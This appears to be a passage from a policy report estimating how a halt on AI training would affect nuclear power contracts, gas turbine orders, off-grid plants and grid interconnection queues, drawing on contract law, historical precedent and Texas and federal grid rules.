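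An AI company might argue that it bought power to train models just as Henry rented rooms to see a coronation. A well-known American decision, *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.*, suggests that it would lose. An Indiana utility had agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years. The price climbed from $24 to $44 a ton, and buying electricity from neighboring utilities became cheaper than burning the coal. State regulators told the utility to buy the cheaper electricity where it could, which meant that it could not expect ratepayers to cover the cost of the coal. The utility stopped taking deliveries and argued that the regulators' orders excused it. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Posner (1986), disagreed and upheld damages of $181 million.

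Posner reasoned that a fixed-price contract puts the risk of falling prices on the buyer, and that government action is an ordinary reason for prices to fall. He saw frustration and impracticability as ways to assign a risk to the party better able to bear it, so they don't apply when the contract has already assigned that risk. This reasoning fits a PPA well, because an AI company can't prevent a ban on training but can judge the chance of one better than a reactor owner can. The company could also use the electricity for inference or sell it, whereas Henry had little use for the rooms without a coronation.

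A buyer could cite Posner's statement that it would have been a true case of force majeure if regulators had ordered the utility to close a plant because of a safety or pollution hazard. A law that switched off data centers, as the superintelligence ban would on a literal reading, looks more like such an order than like the orders in the coal case. But the utility's contract excused it if a government act prevented it from "utilizing" the coal, while the EEI agreement requires an event that prevents a party from performing. A buyer would have the best chance if the law had closed the data center and its power, delivered over a private line, could not go anywhere else. The court was applying Indiana law, and judges in other states could decide differently.

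### What reselling the power would cost

Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the Crane Clean Energy Center, an 835 MW reactor in Pennsylvania, for 20 years. If the reactor runs at 90% of full output on average, it will generate 835 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 6.58 million MWh a year. The companies have not published the price, so assume that Microsoft pays $100 per MWh and that the market price is $55. If Microsoft no longer needed the power and resold all of it, its annual loss would be:

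6.58 million MWh × ($100 − $55) = about $296 million

Without resale it would lose the whole annual bill of $658 million. The result depends heavily on the market price:

| Assumed market price per MWh | Income from resale | Buyer's annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| $75 | $494 million | $165 million |
| $55 | $362 million | $296 million |
| $35 | $230 million | $428 million |

A broad halt could push down the market price of power, because many AI companies would be selling it at once. The size of the drop would depend on how much of that power other users wanted.

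There is little public evidence on what tech companies pay for nuclear power. One rough check is Amazon's contract for power from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which the seller, Talen Energy, expects to bring in about $18 billion. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Guiding Your Historic Deals*, the contract covers up to 1,920 MW over 17 years. If Amazon took the full amount from the first day, with the plant at 90% output, it would pay an average of about $70 per MWh. But deliveries may not reach full volume until 2032. If they rise steadily until then, the average is closer to $90. An assumed price of $100 is plausible for a reactor that the seller first has to repair, but it could easily be off by $20 in either direction.

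Microsoft could afford such a loss. It made a profit of about $102 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, and $296 million is 0.3% of that.

Leaving the contract would save Microsoft very little. With 20 years to run and a discount rate of 7%, losses of $296 million a year have a present value of about $3.1 billion. A termination payment would be roughly the same amount, so Microsoft would be paying for the same losses in advance and giving up the power as well. If it kept the contract and resold the power on short-term contracts during a two-year halt, it would lose about $590 million and could use the power again afterward. A buyer that expected training to resume within a few years would therefore have good reason to keep its contract, and some power would be available for AI when the halt ended.

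### The three reactor restarts

The United States is trying to restart three closed reactors, and the government is lending up to $4.4 billion for the projects. The Associated Press knew of no commercial reactor anywhere that had generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it (*US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, 2026).

| Reactor | Size | Status in late 2026 | Buyers | Federal loan |
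|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Restart planned for 2027, license approvals pending | Microsoft, 20 years | $1 billion |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | About 610 MW | Regulators still have to approve the restart | Google for most of the output, 25 years | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | Fuel loaded, final tests ahead | Electric cooperatives, long-term | $1.5 billion |

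Crane is the former Three Mile Island unit 1, which closed in 2019. *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that its owner, Constellation, said in September that work was ahead of schedule. The company still needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve an exemption and three license amendments. Power deliveries to Microsoft depend on such approvals, according to Constellation's results for 2025, so if the NRC refused them, Microsoft would have no electricity from Crane to pay for.

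Constellation would still have to repay its government loan if Microsoft stopped paying. The Department of Energy's *EDF Project* describes the loan as backed by the company's full credit and balance sheet, not just by the reactor, so taxpayers would lose money only if Constellation, the country's largest nuclear operator, failed. The loan matures in October 2055, about eight years after a 20-year contract starting in 2027 would end.

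Crane's power would also be easy to redirect. In June, federal regulators let Constellation transfer to Crane a Philadelphia plant's rights to deliver 760 MW of capacity to the grid, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. The reactor will feed the PJM grid rather than supply a Microsoft building directly, so a new buyer would not need a new power line.

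Duane Arnold is further from restarting. Its owner, NextEra Energy, finalized the federal loan in September 2026, according to Walton (2026), in *NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*. Regulators had yet to approve the restart, according to Stan (2026), in *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google*. When Google and NextEra announced their deal in October 2025, they were aiming to restart the plant in early 2029. The plant closed in 2020, after a storm damaged it a few months before its planned retirement. At the time, Iowa customers were expecting to save $300 million by replacing its power with cheaper sources, including wind, according to the Associated Press. This suggests NextEra would struggle to find another buyer at a price close to Google's.

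Palisades depends much less on AI. Its main buyers are Wolverine Power Cooperative in Michigan and Hoosier Energy, a cooperative in Indiana, which supply homes, farms and businesses. A training halt would not remove that demand, although it could lower market prices and leave the cooperatives' members paying more than necessary. The restart is also nearly complete. By November 30, the plant's owner, Holtec, had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and closed the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). It still had to test the safety systems, heat the reactor to operating conditions, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

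### What would happen to projects at each stage

A buyer may have to pay for a power plant that nobody finishes. In the coal case, the court refused to order the utility to keep taking coal, and the mine, which had no other customer, closed. Posner pointed out that when a product costs more to make than it is worth, the buyer can pay the seller more than its lost profit to cancel, leaving both better off.

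The same bargain could end a power project. Suppose a buyer has promised $100 per MWh for the output of an unfinished plant, and the market price is $55. Completing and running the plant would cost the owner another $70 per MWh, spread over its future output. If the plant is finished, the owner earns $30 per MWh and the buyer loses $45 per MWh reselling the power. If the buyer instead pays the owner $38 per MWh to cancel, both gain, and the plant never opens. But if the work is further along and the remaining cost is $40 per MWh, finishing earns the owner $60. That is more than the buyer would lose, so the buyer cannot offer enough to stop the project.

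The plant is worth finishing only if its remaining cost is below the market price of $55. The $100 contract price affects how much money changes hands but not whether the plant gets built. This assumes the two sides can reach a deal and expect the halt to last. If they expected a short halt, the buyer might want the plant finished even at a higher remaining cost.

Projects that have not started would be the easiest to cancel, because nearly all of their cost is still to come. Most of the small modular reactors planned for data centers, which are designs of up to about 300 MW that companies hope to build largely in factories, are at this stage. Many of the agreements are only plans to develop a reactor, or depend on licenses that the developer doesn't have yet. Amazon's deal with Talen commits Talen to supply 1,920 MW from the existing Susquehanna plant, but the companies are only exploring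 the possibility of small reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. Some buyers have put money in early. *The Strategic Pause*, from the investor newsletter uraniumunleashed, reports that Meta's partnership with the reactor developer Oklo includes prepayments for fuel. Meta might lose that money, but it would be small next to the cost of building reactors.

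Upgrades to existing reactors, called uprates, are also mostly still to come. In October 2026, Google signed a 20-year PPA to support 890 MW of them at 11 Constellation reactors (Patel 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the deal at $4.3 billion. If that is all construction cost, the uprates cost $4.8 million per MW, about two and a half times as much per MW as restarting Crane. In a halt, many of these upgrades would probably not be worth finishing at market prices. But because the work is spread over several reactors, the companies could complete the upgrades that were well advanced and drop the rest.

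It is less clear whether the half-finished restarts would be worth completing. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* puts project spending on the Crane restart at about $1.6 billion. If the market price is again $55 per MWh and running the reactor costs $40 per MWh, Crane would earn about $99 million a year without Microsoft. Over 20 years, at a 7% discount rate, those earnings are worth about $1.05 billion today. Constellation would not have started a $1.6 billion project for that return, but once it had spent the first $0.55 billion, about a third of the total, finishing would cost less than the reactor was worth. With the restart planned for 2027, it has very likely passed that point. Payments from PJM's capacity market, an auction that pays plants for being available, would add to the reactor's value.

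On the same assumptions, Duane Arnold would be worth about $0.76 billion without Google's contract. The restart will cost at least $1.9 billion if NextEra uses the whole federal loan for it, so NextEra would have to spend more than $1.1 billion before finishing the reactor to sell power at market prices would be worthwhile. A halt in early 2027 could well come before NextEra has spent that much. Of the three restarts, a halt would be most likely to stop Duane Arnold's, and Google might then have to compensate NextEra for a reactor that never restarted.

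These estimates depend on a margin of only $15 per MWh between the market price and the running cost. If a halt pushed the market price below $40 per MWh, neither reactor would cover its running costs without its tech buyer. All three plants closed early once before, largely because their electricity was too expensive.

Most of the nuclear power that AI companies have under contract comes from reactors already running. Vistra, another power producer, has 20-year contracts to sell Amazon up to 1,200 MW from Comanche Peak in Texas and Meta more than 2,600 MW from its plants in PJM, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. With Susquehanna, these contracts total about 5.7 GW, more than twice the capacity of the three restarts, although Meta's share includes uprates that Vistra has yet to build. These reactors supplied the grid for decades before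 AI companies wanted their power, and a halt would give their owners little reason to close them unless market prices fell below their running costs. Any loss would fall on the buyers or, if a buyer went bankrupt, on owners who had counted on a higher price.

Constellation's newest PPAs with running reactors last 15 to 20 years and do not start until between 2029 and 2032, according to American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Until then Constellation can sell the power to others, so a two-year halt beginning in 2027 might cost the buyers nothing. One buyer is Walmart, which will take 176 MW from the Dresden plant in Illinois, mainly for a distribution center. Its contract shows that companies outside AI will also buy nuclear power, but it covers only about 3% as much capacity as the Amazon and Meta deals.

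## Gas turbines and on-site power plants

Most of AI companies' nuclear power comes from existing reactors, but most of the gas plants planned for AI have not been built. Developers have to reserve turbines years before construction starts, so at the time of a halt, many gas projects would consist only of a turbine reservation.

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which yields about 50% more electricity from the same fuel. The consultant Mark Nelson told Fortune that only a few companies can make the most efficient gas turbines.

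### How a company buys a turbine

The buyer usually starts by signing a slot reservation agreement and paying a deposit, generally nonrefundable, for a place in the maker's production schedule. The buyer later converts the slot into a firm order, which fixes the model, price and delivery date, then makes progress payments while the factory builds the turbine and has paid nearly the whole price by delivery. Oglethorpe Power, a cooperative in Georgia, reserved a slot in late 2024, and the American turbine maker GE Vernova expected to book the firm order in 2025.

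Recent contracts are private, but older ones show how much it can cost to cancel a turbine order. In a turbine contract filed in 2001, the Virginia power cooperative ODEC agreed to pay $82.7 million, starting with a nonrefundable 10%, so cancelling right after that payment would have cost it at least $8.3 million. Mountainview Power Company and General Electric's *Purchase Agreement* (1999), for four turbines in California, has a single schedule for payments and termination. In such schedules, the cancellation charge usually rises as work proceeds, because the manufacturer has bought parts and used factory time for the order.

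The position of a buyer of a $100 million turbine might develop as follows. The first payment on the firm order is 10%, the same as ODEC's, and the other amounts are illustrative.

| Stage | Paid so far | Lost by cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Slot reserved | $5 million | $5 million |
| Firm order signed | $10 million | $10 million |
| Halfway through manufacture | $50 million | About $50 million |
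| Ready to ship | $95 million | Nearly everything, so the buyer would do better to take the turbine and resell it |

GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, is also exposed. Its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* warns investors that some companies that have reserved turbines may never order them, which could leave the factories GE Vernova is expanding idle. It also lists hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, among the customers with which GE Vernova has limited experience.

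### How long the queue is

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had firm orders for 53 GW of gas turbines and reservations for another 63 GW, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Eighteen months earlier, it had 9 GW of reservations (GE Vernova, 2025). The company planned to raise output to 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030.

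At that pace, the firm orders would keep GE Vernova's factories busy until about the end of 2028, and the reservations would fill them until early 2031. This fits Martucci's (2026) report in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company was taking reservations for 2031. If a halt in 2027 led most reservation holders to give up their slots, the factories could run short of work from 2029, and each holder would lose only its deposit.

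The queue kept growing in the autumn. GE Vernova expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report. The $197 billion in the title is the company's backlog across all its businesses, including $93 billion for services such as maintaining machines that customers already own. A halt would threaten much less of this service work.

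The other large makers publish fewer figures that can be compared in gigawatts. *Siemens Energy verdient im Rekordjahr 4,1 Milliarden Euro* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy made a profit of €4.1 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, and *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (Windkraft-Journal, 2026) reports a record order backlog. ServerNews reports that Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is upgrading its turbine factories to meet demand from AI data centers, and that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility, a newer competitor, has overtaken Siemens Energy in American gas turbine orders.

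Nobody outside these companies knows exactly how much of the queue depends on AI. GE Vernova has about 100 buyers for its gas equipment, and 20% of them are data center operators, according to ServerNews. Hyperscalers accounted for about a third of paid reservations in late 2025, according to a summary by Particle News. Neither figure appears to include utilities that buy turbines to serve data centers, so the total share is probably higher.

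### Reselling a turbine on order

A place in the queue for gas turbines is worth money while the queue is long. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expected its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. A company that ordered early therefore has a lower price and an earlier delivery date than a new customer can get. The manufacturer normally has to approve a transfer of the order, but it has little reason to refuse a buyer with good credit.

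An order is worth roughly the market price of the turbine minus what the holder still owes the maker. Suppose a company ordered a turbine for $100 million in 2025 and has paid $40 million, so it owes $60 million. If a similar turbine now costs $150 million, the order is worth $90 million, and the company makes $50 million by selling it. If a halt cuts the market price to $80 million, the order is worth $20 million, and the company loses $20 million by selling. If the price falls to $55 million, nobody will take over the order. The company will cancel and lose its $40 million, assuming the contract lets the maker keep what it has received but claim nothing more.

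How far prices fell would depend on how many buyers dropped out. If data center operators hold a fifth of GE Vernova's 116 GW and all of them sell, the remaining 93 GW would still fill the factories until about mid-2030, and most sellers would probably find a buyer. But if half the queue depends on AI, counting the utilities' orders, only 58 GW would remain, enough until early 2029. A new customer would then have little reason to pay extra for another buyer's slot. Some of the remaining buyers might also postpone their plants if they expected the halt to lower electricity prices.

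Foreign buyers could take some of the surplus. GE Vernova's chief executive named Brazil, Qatar, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico among the places where the company was discussing gas turbines, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. All of them except Qatar use 60-hertz electricity, as the United States does. Most other countries use 50 hertz, and a large turbine built for one frequency can't simply switch to the other because it turns at a fixed speed. An unused reservation could be easier to sell abroad than a finished turbine, because before manufacture begins the maker may be able to use the same production slot to build a model for the other frequency.

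### The merchant gas bust of the early 2000s

The United States has already had one mass sale of gas turbines and plants. In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies borrowed heavily to build merchant plants, which sell power into wholesale markets. From 2000 through 2005, the country added nearly 200 GW of gas capacity, equal to about a quarter of its total generating capacity at the start of 2000.

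Developers soon built too many plants, and the price of gas rose from a little over $2 per million British thermal units in 1999 to more than $8 in 2005. The collapse of the energy trader Enron in December 2001 also made lenders wary of the whole industry. Developers abandoned or postponed well over 100 GW of further projects.

Calpine, one of the most ambitious developers, had planned to own 70 GW of plants by 2005. In 2002 it wrote off about $400 million, mainly payments it had forfeited by cancelling orders for turbines and other equipment. It went bankrupt in December 2005 with about 26 GW. NRG Energy, Mirant and PG&E's National Energy Group had already gone bankrupt in 2003. Companies stored turbines they no longer needed or sold them, often at a discount, to utilities and foreign buyers. General Electric's shipments of gas turbines fell by more than half between 2002 and 2004.

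Finished plants also sold cheaply. In 2004 Duke Energy agreed to sell eight plants in the Southeast, with a capacity of 5.3 GW, for $475 million, or about $90 per kilowatt. This was a small fraction of what they had cost to build. The new owner could make money at electricity prices that would have ruined the company that built them, so the plants stayed in use even though their builder had lost money.

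Several half-built plants eventually opened as well. Duke stopped work on some of its projects in 2002. Nevada Power bought one near Las Vegas two years later and opened it in 2006. The developer Invenergy bought another in Washington State and opened it in 2008. The Mountainview project, for which General Electric had sold the four turbines in 1999, also stalled. Southern California Edison bought it in 2004 and finished it around the end of 2005. In each case, the buyer had a use for the electricity and paid to finish the plant.

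Growing demand used up the surplus within a few years in some regions, but nationally the plants ran far below their potential for much longer. Combined-cycle plants generated only about a third of their maximum output in 2003, 40% in 2008, and 57% in 2022, after shale drilling had made gas cheap and many coal plants had closed. Very few of the builders could have predicted these changes, and many had lost their plants by the time they happened.

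A halt in 2027 would probably leave fewer surplus plants than the gas-plant boom of the early 2000s did, because turbines now arrive more slowly. American developers opened more than 50 GW of gas plants in 2002, while GE Vernova plans to make 20 GW of turbines a year for the whole world. More projects would still be waiting for a turbine, and those projects would be cheaper to cancel. Bankruptcies might also be rarer, since many of today's buyers are utilities or technology companies with other income.

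Unlike some of today's projects, the merchant plants had grid connections, so their new owners could sell power to anyone on the network.

### Plants without a grid connection

*Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes two large off-grid projects in West Texas. Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW gas-powered data center, and 30 miles away Microsoft is developing one of about 2 GW with the oil company Chevron. Their combined capacity would equal more than a tenth of the Texas grid's record peak demand. Such projects are a response to grid delays that can last five to seven years. Pomerantz opposes off-grid plants but acknowledges that many of the proposals are speculative.

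Rives and Dlin (2026), writing for S&P Global, report that about 55 GW of power capacity beside data centers was in the first stages of construction in North America in mid-2026. Gas supplies about 80% of the on-site power that developers are turning to.

If the data center next to an off-grid plant shut down, the plant would have nowhere to send its electricity. The owner could look for another user for the site, such as a bitcoin miner or a company that needs power for inference, but the new user would know the plant had no other buyer and would offer a low price. A halt that stopped only training might do much less harm, because inference could keep the turbines running.

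*Making the Most of Data Centers*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that building plants beside data centers brings few lasting benefits, because developers avoid paying for grid equipment that others could use later. That worry is reasonable for a short halt, but in a long one the owner could build the missing grid connection.

Connecting an on-site plant to the grid would cost much less than building the plant. As an illustration, suppose a 1 GW plant cost $2,500 per kilowatt to build and is 40 miles from a suitable substation. If a new line costs $4 million a mile and the equipment at both ends costs $60 million, the connection costs $220 million, or $220 per kilowatt, which adds less than 9% to the cost of the plant. The 7.6 GW project would need much more than one ordinary line, and the grid might need reinforcing well beyond the site.

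Time is the bigger obstacle to selling power to the grid. The owner would have to apply to connect as a generator, wait for engineers to study the plant's effect on the grid, and then buy land and equipment for the line. Because grid expansion usually takes at least four years, a two-year halt would end before the plant could sell anything. A site whose data center is already connected would have a head start, but the grid operator would still have to check whether the line could safely carry power in the other direction.

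Fuel can limit an on-site plant too. At full output, a 7.6 GW plant using 7 million British thermal units per MWh would burn about 1.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, about half of what one of the largest pipelines out of West Texas carries. If the plant stopped, a producer that had planned to sell it gas might have to cut production or find space in another pipeline. Pipelines there have often been so full that local gas prices fell below zero. The plant's owner might still owe money under its gas contracts, some of which are take-or-pay.

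At other sites, the pipeline may be too small to guarantee gas on the coldest days, so the supplier can interrupt deliveries. A data center with batteries or diesel generators might accept that. But the grid needs power plants most on those days, so a capacity market would probably pay such a plant less, even after it was connected to the grid.

In one respect, off-grid plants pose less financial risk to the public. A utility can't charge ratepayers for a private plant it never agreed to buy, so the plant's owners, lenders and customer would bear the loss from a halt. How Microsoft and Chevron would divide a loss on their project depends on private agreements.

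### Which equipment can be moved

A stranded plant may still contain machines that other users want. Large combined-cycle turbines are scarce, so many developers are using smaller equipment, some of which is easy to move. The sizes below are typical industry figures.

| Equipment | Usual size of one unit | What the owner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine on a trailer | Up to about 35 MW | Drive it to another site and start it within weeks |
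| Gas engine | About 1–20 MW | Move the smaller ones in containers; larger ones need new foundations |
| Fuel cell | Hundreds of kilowatts | Move it in modules |
| Aeroderivative turbine, based on a jet engine | About 30–100 MW | Take it apart and reinstall it over several months |
| Combined-cycle plant | Hundreds of MW or more | Resell the turbines and generators, but leave most of the site work behind |

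Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Their owner can remove modules gradually as the site's load falls and keep the rest running. But the parts that carry out the reaction wear out after several years, so a used fuel cell may soon need an expensive refit.

Data center companies often rent mobile turbines. During a halt, they would normally owe rent until the contract ended, even if the turbines sat idle. The turbine company would then have to find another customer, and in a broad halt many of its machines might come back at once.

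xAI used aeroderivative turbines at its Colossus site near Memphis while it waited for a grid connection, as Pomerantz describes. Grid operators usually run such machines for short periods, when demand is high, because they are less efficient than combined-cycle plants. At a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, a turbine that needs 9.5 million of them per MWh spends $38 on fuel, while a combined-cycle plant that needs 6.5 million spends $26. A data center in a hurry may gladly pay the extra $12. In a wholesale market, the same turbine would often stand idle while the cheaper plant ran.

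The equipment that is easiest to move would mostly become backup or peak-time capacity somewhere else. Large combined-cycle plants are more likely to stay where they are. They can run for up to 45 years, according to Legal Planet, so an owner that expected AI work to resume and could afford the upkeep could preserve one. An isolated plant might be the most likely to remain available to AI developers because it has so few other customers.

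### Developers' caution about the 2030s

Some companies appeared to be growing more cautious in 2026 even without a halt. S&P Global had recorded double-digit growth in planned American fossil-fuel capacity every quarter since May 2024, but Rives and Dlin report that growth fell to 1% in the second quarter of 2026. Plants in planning or early construction totaled 156.9 GW, about 98% of it gas. The count Axios reported in mid-2026 was more than twice as high, so the totals are not comparable, but the slowdown within S&P's series is still informative.

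Gregory Gangelhoff of the consultancy E3 told S&P that developers may be holding back plants that would not open for another five or six years. He thought more power would clearly be useful for the next three years but saw "a lot of uncertainty" after 2030. The range of forecasts supports him. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centers' annual electricity needs in 2030 could vary by as much as 322 million MWh, or about 37 GW averaged over the year. The uncertainty grows in later years.

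A single quarter is weak evidence, and the slowdown has other possible causes. Developers may have been busy getting permits and financing for projects they had already announced. A communications consultant told S&P that companies also wanted to avoid announcing gas plants in an election year, when opponents of data centers might target them. If so, some plans may have continued in private.

The evidence on turbine orders is mixed. GE Vernova's total orders and reservations grew by 16 GW in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and reaching its year-end target of at least 130 GW would take at least another 14 GW over the whole second half. *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*, a November headline from Industrial Info Resources, also describes a slowdown. Yet Turbomachinery Magazine reports that the company's talks with customers already extended to 2032 and beyond.

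Companies can reserve turbines for the 2030s even if they doubt they will need the plants. The deposit is a small part of the turbine's price, and the developer can see how demand develops before paying the rest. If a halt began in 2027, many of the gas plants planned for the 2030s would consist of little more than a deposit, a site and some permit applications. Cancelling them would be cheap, but they would provide no power for AI developers when training resumed.

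## Grid connections and places in the queue

A reactor or gas plant on the grid can't supply a new data center until the utility connects the data center too. A developer that gave up its connection during a halt might have to repeat years of studies and construction afterward. How much of that work it could keep would depend on how far the project had got.

### What a customer holds at each stage

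The rules differ between utilities, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Stage | What the customer has | How it can lose it | What it loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue position | A right to a study, with no promise of power | Missing a deadline for data, site documents or fees | Study fees and sometimes part of a deposit |
| Completed study | An estimate of the available capacity and the upgrades needed | Waiting until other projects make the study out of date | The same, plus the cost of the study work |
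| Signed agreement | A contract for a set capacity from a set date | Missing payments or construction milestones | Some or all of its security, plus the utility's costs so far |
| Built substation | Equipment that can deliver power once the utility and grid operator approve | Leaving it unused, if the contract lets the utility reclaim capacity | Most of what it paid for the substation, plus any exit fee |

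A developer generally can't move a queue position to a distant site, because engineers study the effect of a new load at a particular point on the grid. The developer can often sell the company that owns the site and holds the agreement with the utility, though the utility may have to consent. Utilities usually let customers reduce the capacity they have reserved, since a smaller load is easier to serve, but may charge for the reduction if they have already built for the larger load. Some utilities, including AEP Ohio, have rules for reassigning capacity to another customer.

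Texas has some of the most detailed rules. In June 2026, the state adopted Batch Zero, a process in which ERCOT studies many large requests together instead of one at a time. It covers loads of 75 MW or more and sorts them into three classes. A "base load" is a project that is already running or that engineers have studied enough, and it keeps the capacity allocated to it in earlier studies (ERCOT, 2026). A "studied load" must wait for the new study to learn its capacity, and any other project must wait for a later batch.

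For some unfinished projects to count as base loads, their developers had to declare that they had hired contractors, told the utility to start building and dealt with the equipment that takes longest to obtain. In an August presentation to state regulators, ERCOT (2026) gave purchase orders and delivery schedules as examples of further proof. Rules like these would make it risky to cut spending during a halt, because a developer that cancelled its transformer orders could lose the evidence that entitled it to its place in the queue.

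A developer can also lose its place over smaller failures. Each project has to submit a computer model of how its load would behave on the grid, and ERCOT accepted only about 18% of the first 290 models on initial review. Developers have 24 days to fix their data or leave the batch. In July, developers filed 41 requests for exceptions to the eligibility rules. ERCOT planned to consider the nine about late financial security but not the 21 that asked to skip the required study.

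One campus can hold capacity in two classes. The data center company Core Scientific received conditional base-load status for the 300 MW it already had at Pecos in West Texas, and studied-load status for another 300 MW there. It had paid the required collateral but would not know its final allocation until Batch Zero ended, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*.

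Developers that leave the Texas queue could lose most of their deposits. Under a rule the state's utility commission had proposed, a withdrawing project would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of its remaining security, and the rest would benefit ratepayers. *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, from the law firm Foley, notes that the commission might allow larger refunds because the state wants a shorter queue.

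The size of the refund affects when developers leave. Suppose a developer has paid $50 million in security for a 1 GW campus ($50,000 per MW), and the utility has spent $5 million on the project. If the developer withdraws, it gets back 20% of the remaining $45 million, or $9 million. Waiting a year only delays that refund, which costs the developer about $0.7 million at 8% interest. If the refund were 80%, or $36 million, waiting would cost about $2.9 million a year. A small refund discourages speculative requests, but it also encourages developers that have already paid to keep their places during a halt, at least until the next payment or construction deadline.

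### Texas Senate Bill 6 and the federal rules

Batch Zero builds on Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law that directs regulators to set connection standards for loads of 75 MW or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and provide financial security. They must also disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, which helps planners find duplicates. Large customers that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency.

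The law also makes it harder for a data center to take over an existing power plant. A plant that was on the ERCOT grid by September 2025 needs the utility commission's approval before sharing a connection with a new large customer. As a result, fewer older plants would depend on a single data center in a halt.

There is no comparable national rule. Connecting a data center involves both the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, and the states, which regulate service to retail customers. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked FERC to take charge of connecting loads above 20 MW to the transmission grid. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC's orders of June 2026 stopped short of what the administration wanted. FERC found that the regional grid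 operators' rules appeared inadequate and told the operators to respond. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that one commissioner said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed.

In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large loads that had no matching new generation, saying the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Five grid operators then filed new proposals in November, which Patel calls sweeping (2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Others focused on clearer costs, flexible loads, and customers that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid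 operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Until FERC rules on these proposals, each region would apply its own queue rules during a national halt. Texas would go on using its own rules even after a FERC ruling, because ERCOT is largely outside FERC's authority. If many data centers withdrew partway through a joint review like PJM's, engineers might have to redo their work for the power plants in the same review.

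### Which equipment other customers could use

Some kinds of grid-connection equipment would be much more useful than others if the campus never opened. The costs below are illustrative, for a campus of about 1 GW.

| Part | Cost | Use without the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and circuit breakers | $60 million | The utility can move them |
| Foundations, steelwork and control building | $60 million | Little, unless another large customer takes the site |
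| 20-mile line to the campus alone | $80 million | Little, apart from scrap |
| Upgrades to regional lines | $300 million | Other customers can use them as demand grows |

Circuit breakers, which disconnect a line when there is a fault, come in standard voltage classes, so another substation can often use them. Large transformers are harder to move. One can weigh hundreds of tons, and crews usually have to drain its oil and put it on a special rail car or trailer. Manufacturers also build each one for particular voltages, so the new site has to match. But new transformers take so long to arrive that another utility might well take a used one despite the inconvenience.

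If moving and testing the equipment cost $10 million, the utility would save $50 million on another project. It would lose $140 million on the rest of the substation and the dedicated line, or 28% of the $500 million total. It could also lose money on the regional lines, depending on how soon other customers needed them. Lines into the oil and gas fields of West Texas, for example, would have users even without data centers, but a line planned mainly for a cluster of new campuses might carry little power for years.

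Another data center would be the best customer for an unused substation, but in a broad halt there might not be one that needs it. Few factories need more than a few hundred megawatts, and the site might not suit a factory as well as a data center. A large battery could use some of the equipment, but only after a new study of its effect on the grid.

Moving the transformers would also slow a restart of AI development. The utility could leave a working connection in place through a two-year halt, but if it moved the transformers elsewhere, the developer might wait another two or three years for replacements. A developer that expected to come back would have good reason to pay the utility to leave the transformers in place.

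### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, its main grid operator, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before approving any more connections. ERCOT was then considering requests for about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centers, according to the governor's office in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero, its study of large connection requests, and stopped letting data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more start drawing power.

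The order let existing data centers keep running and developers keep building. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) concluded that the order was not a moratorium on data center development. Factories and other large customers could still connect, as could data centers between 25 and 75 MW, although the data centers had to answer questions about their effects on local communities. ERCOT knew of 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of that size that had yet to connect, with a total load of about 8.8 GW. Foley thought that projects with their own power and no ERCOT connection might also be exempt.

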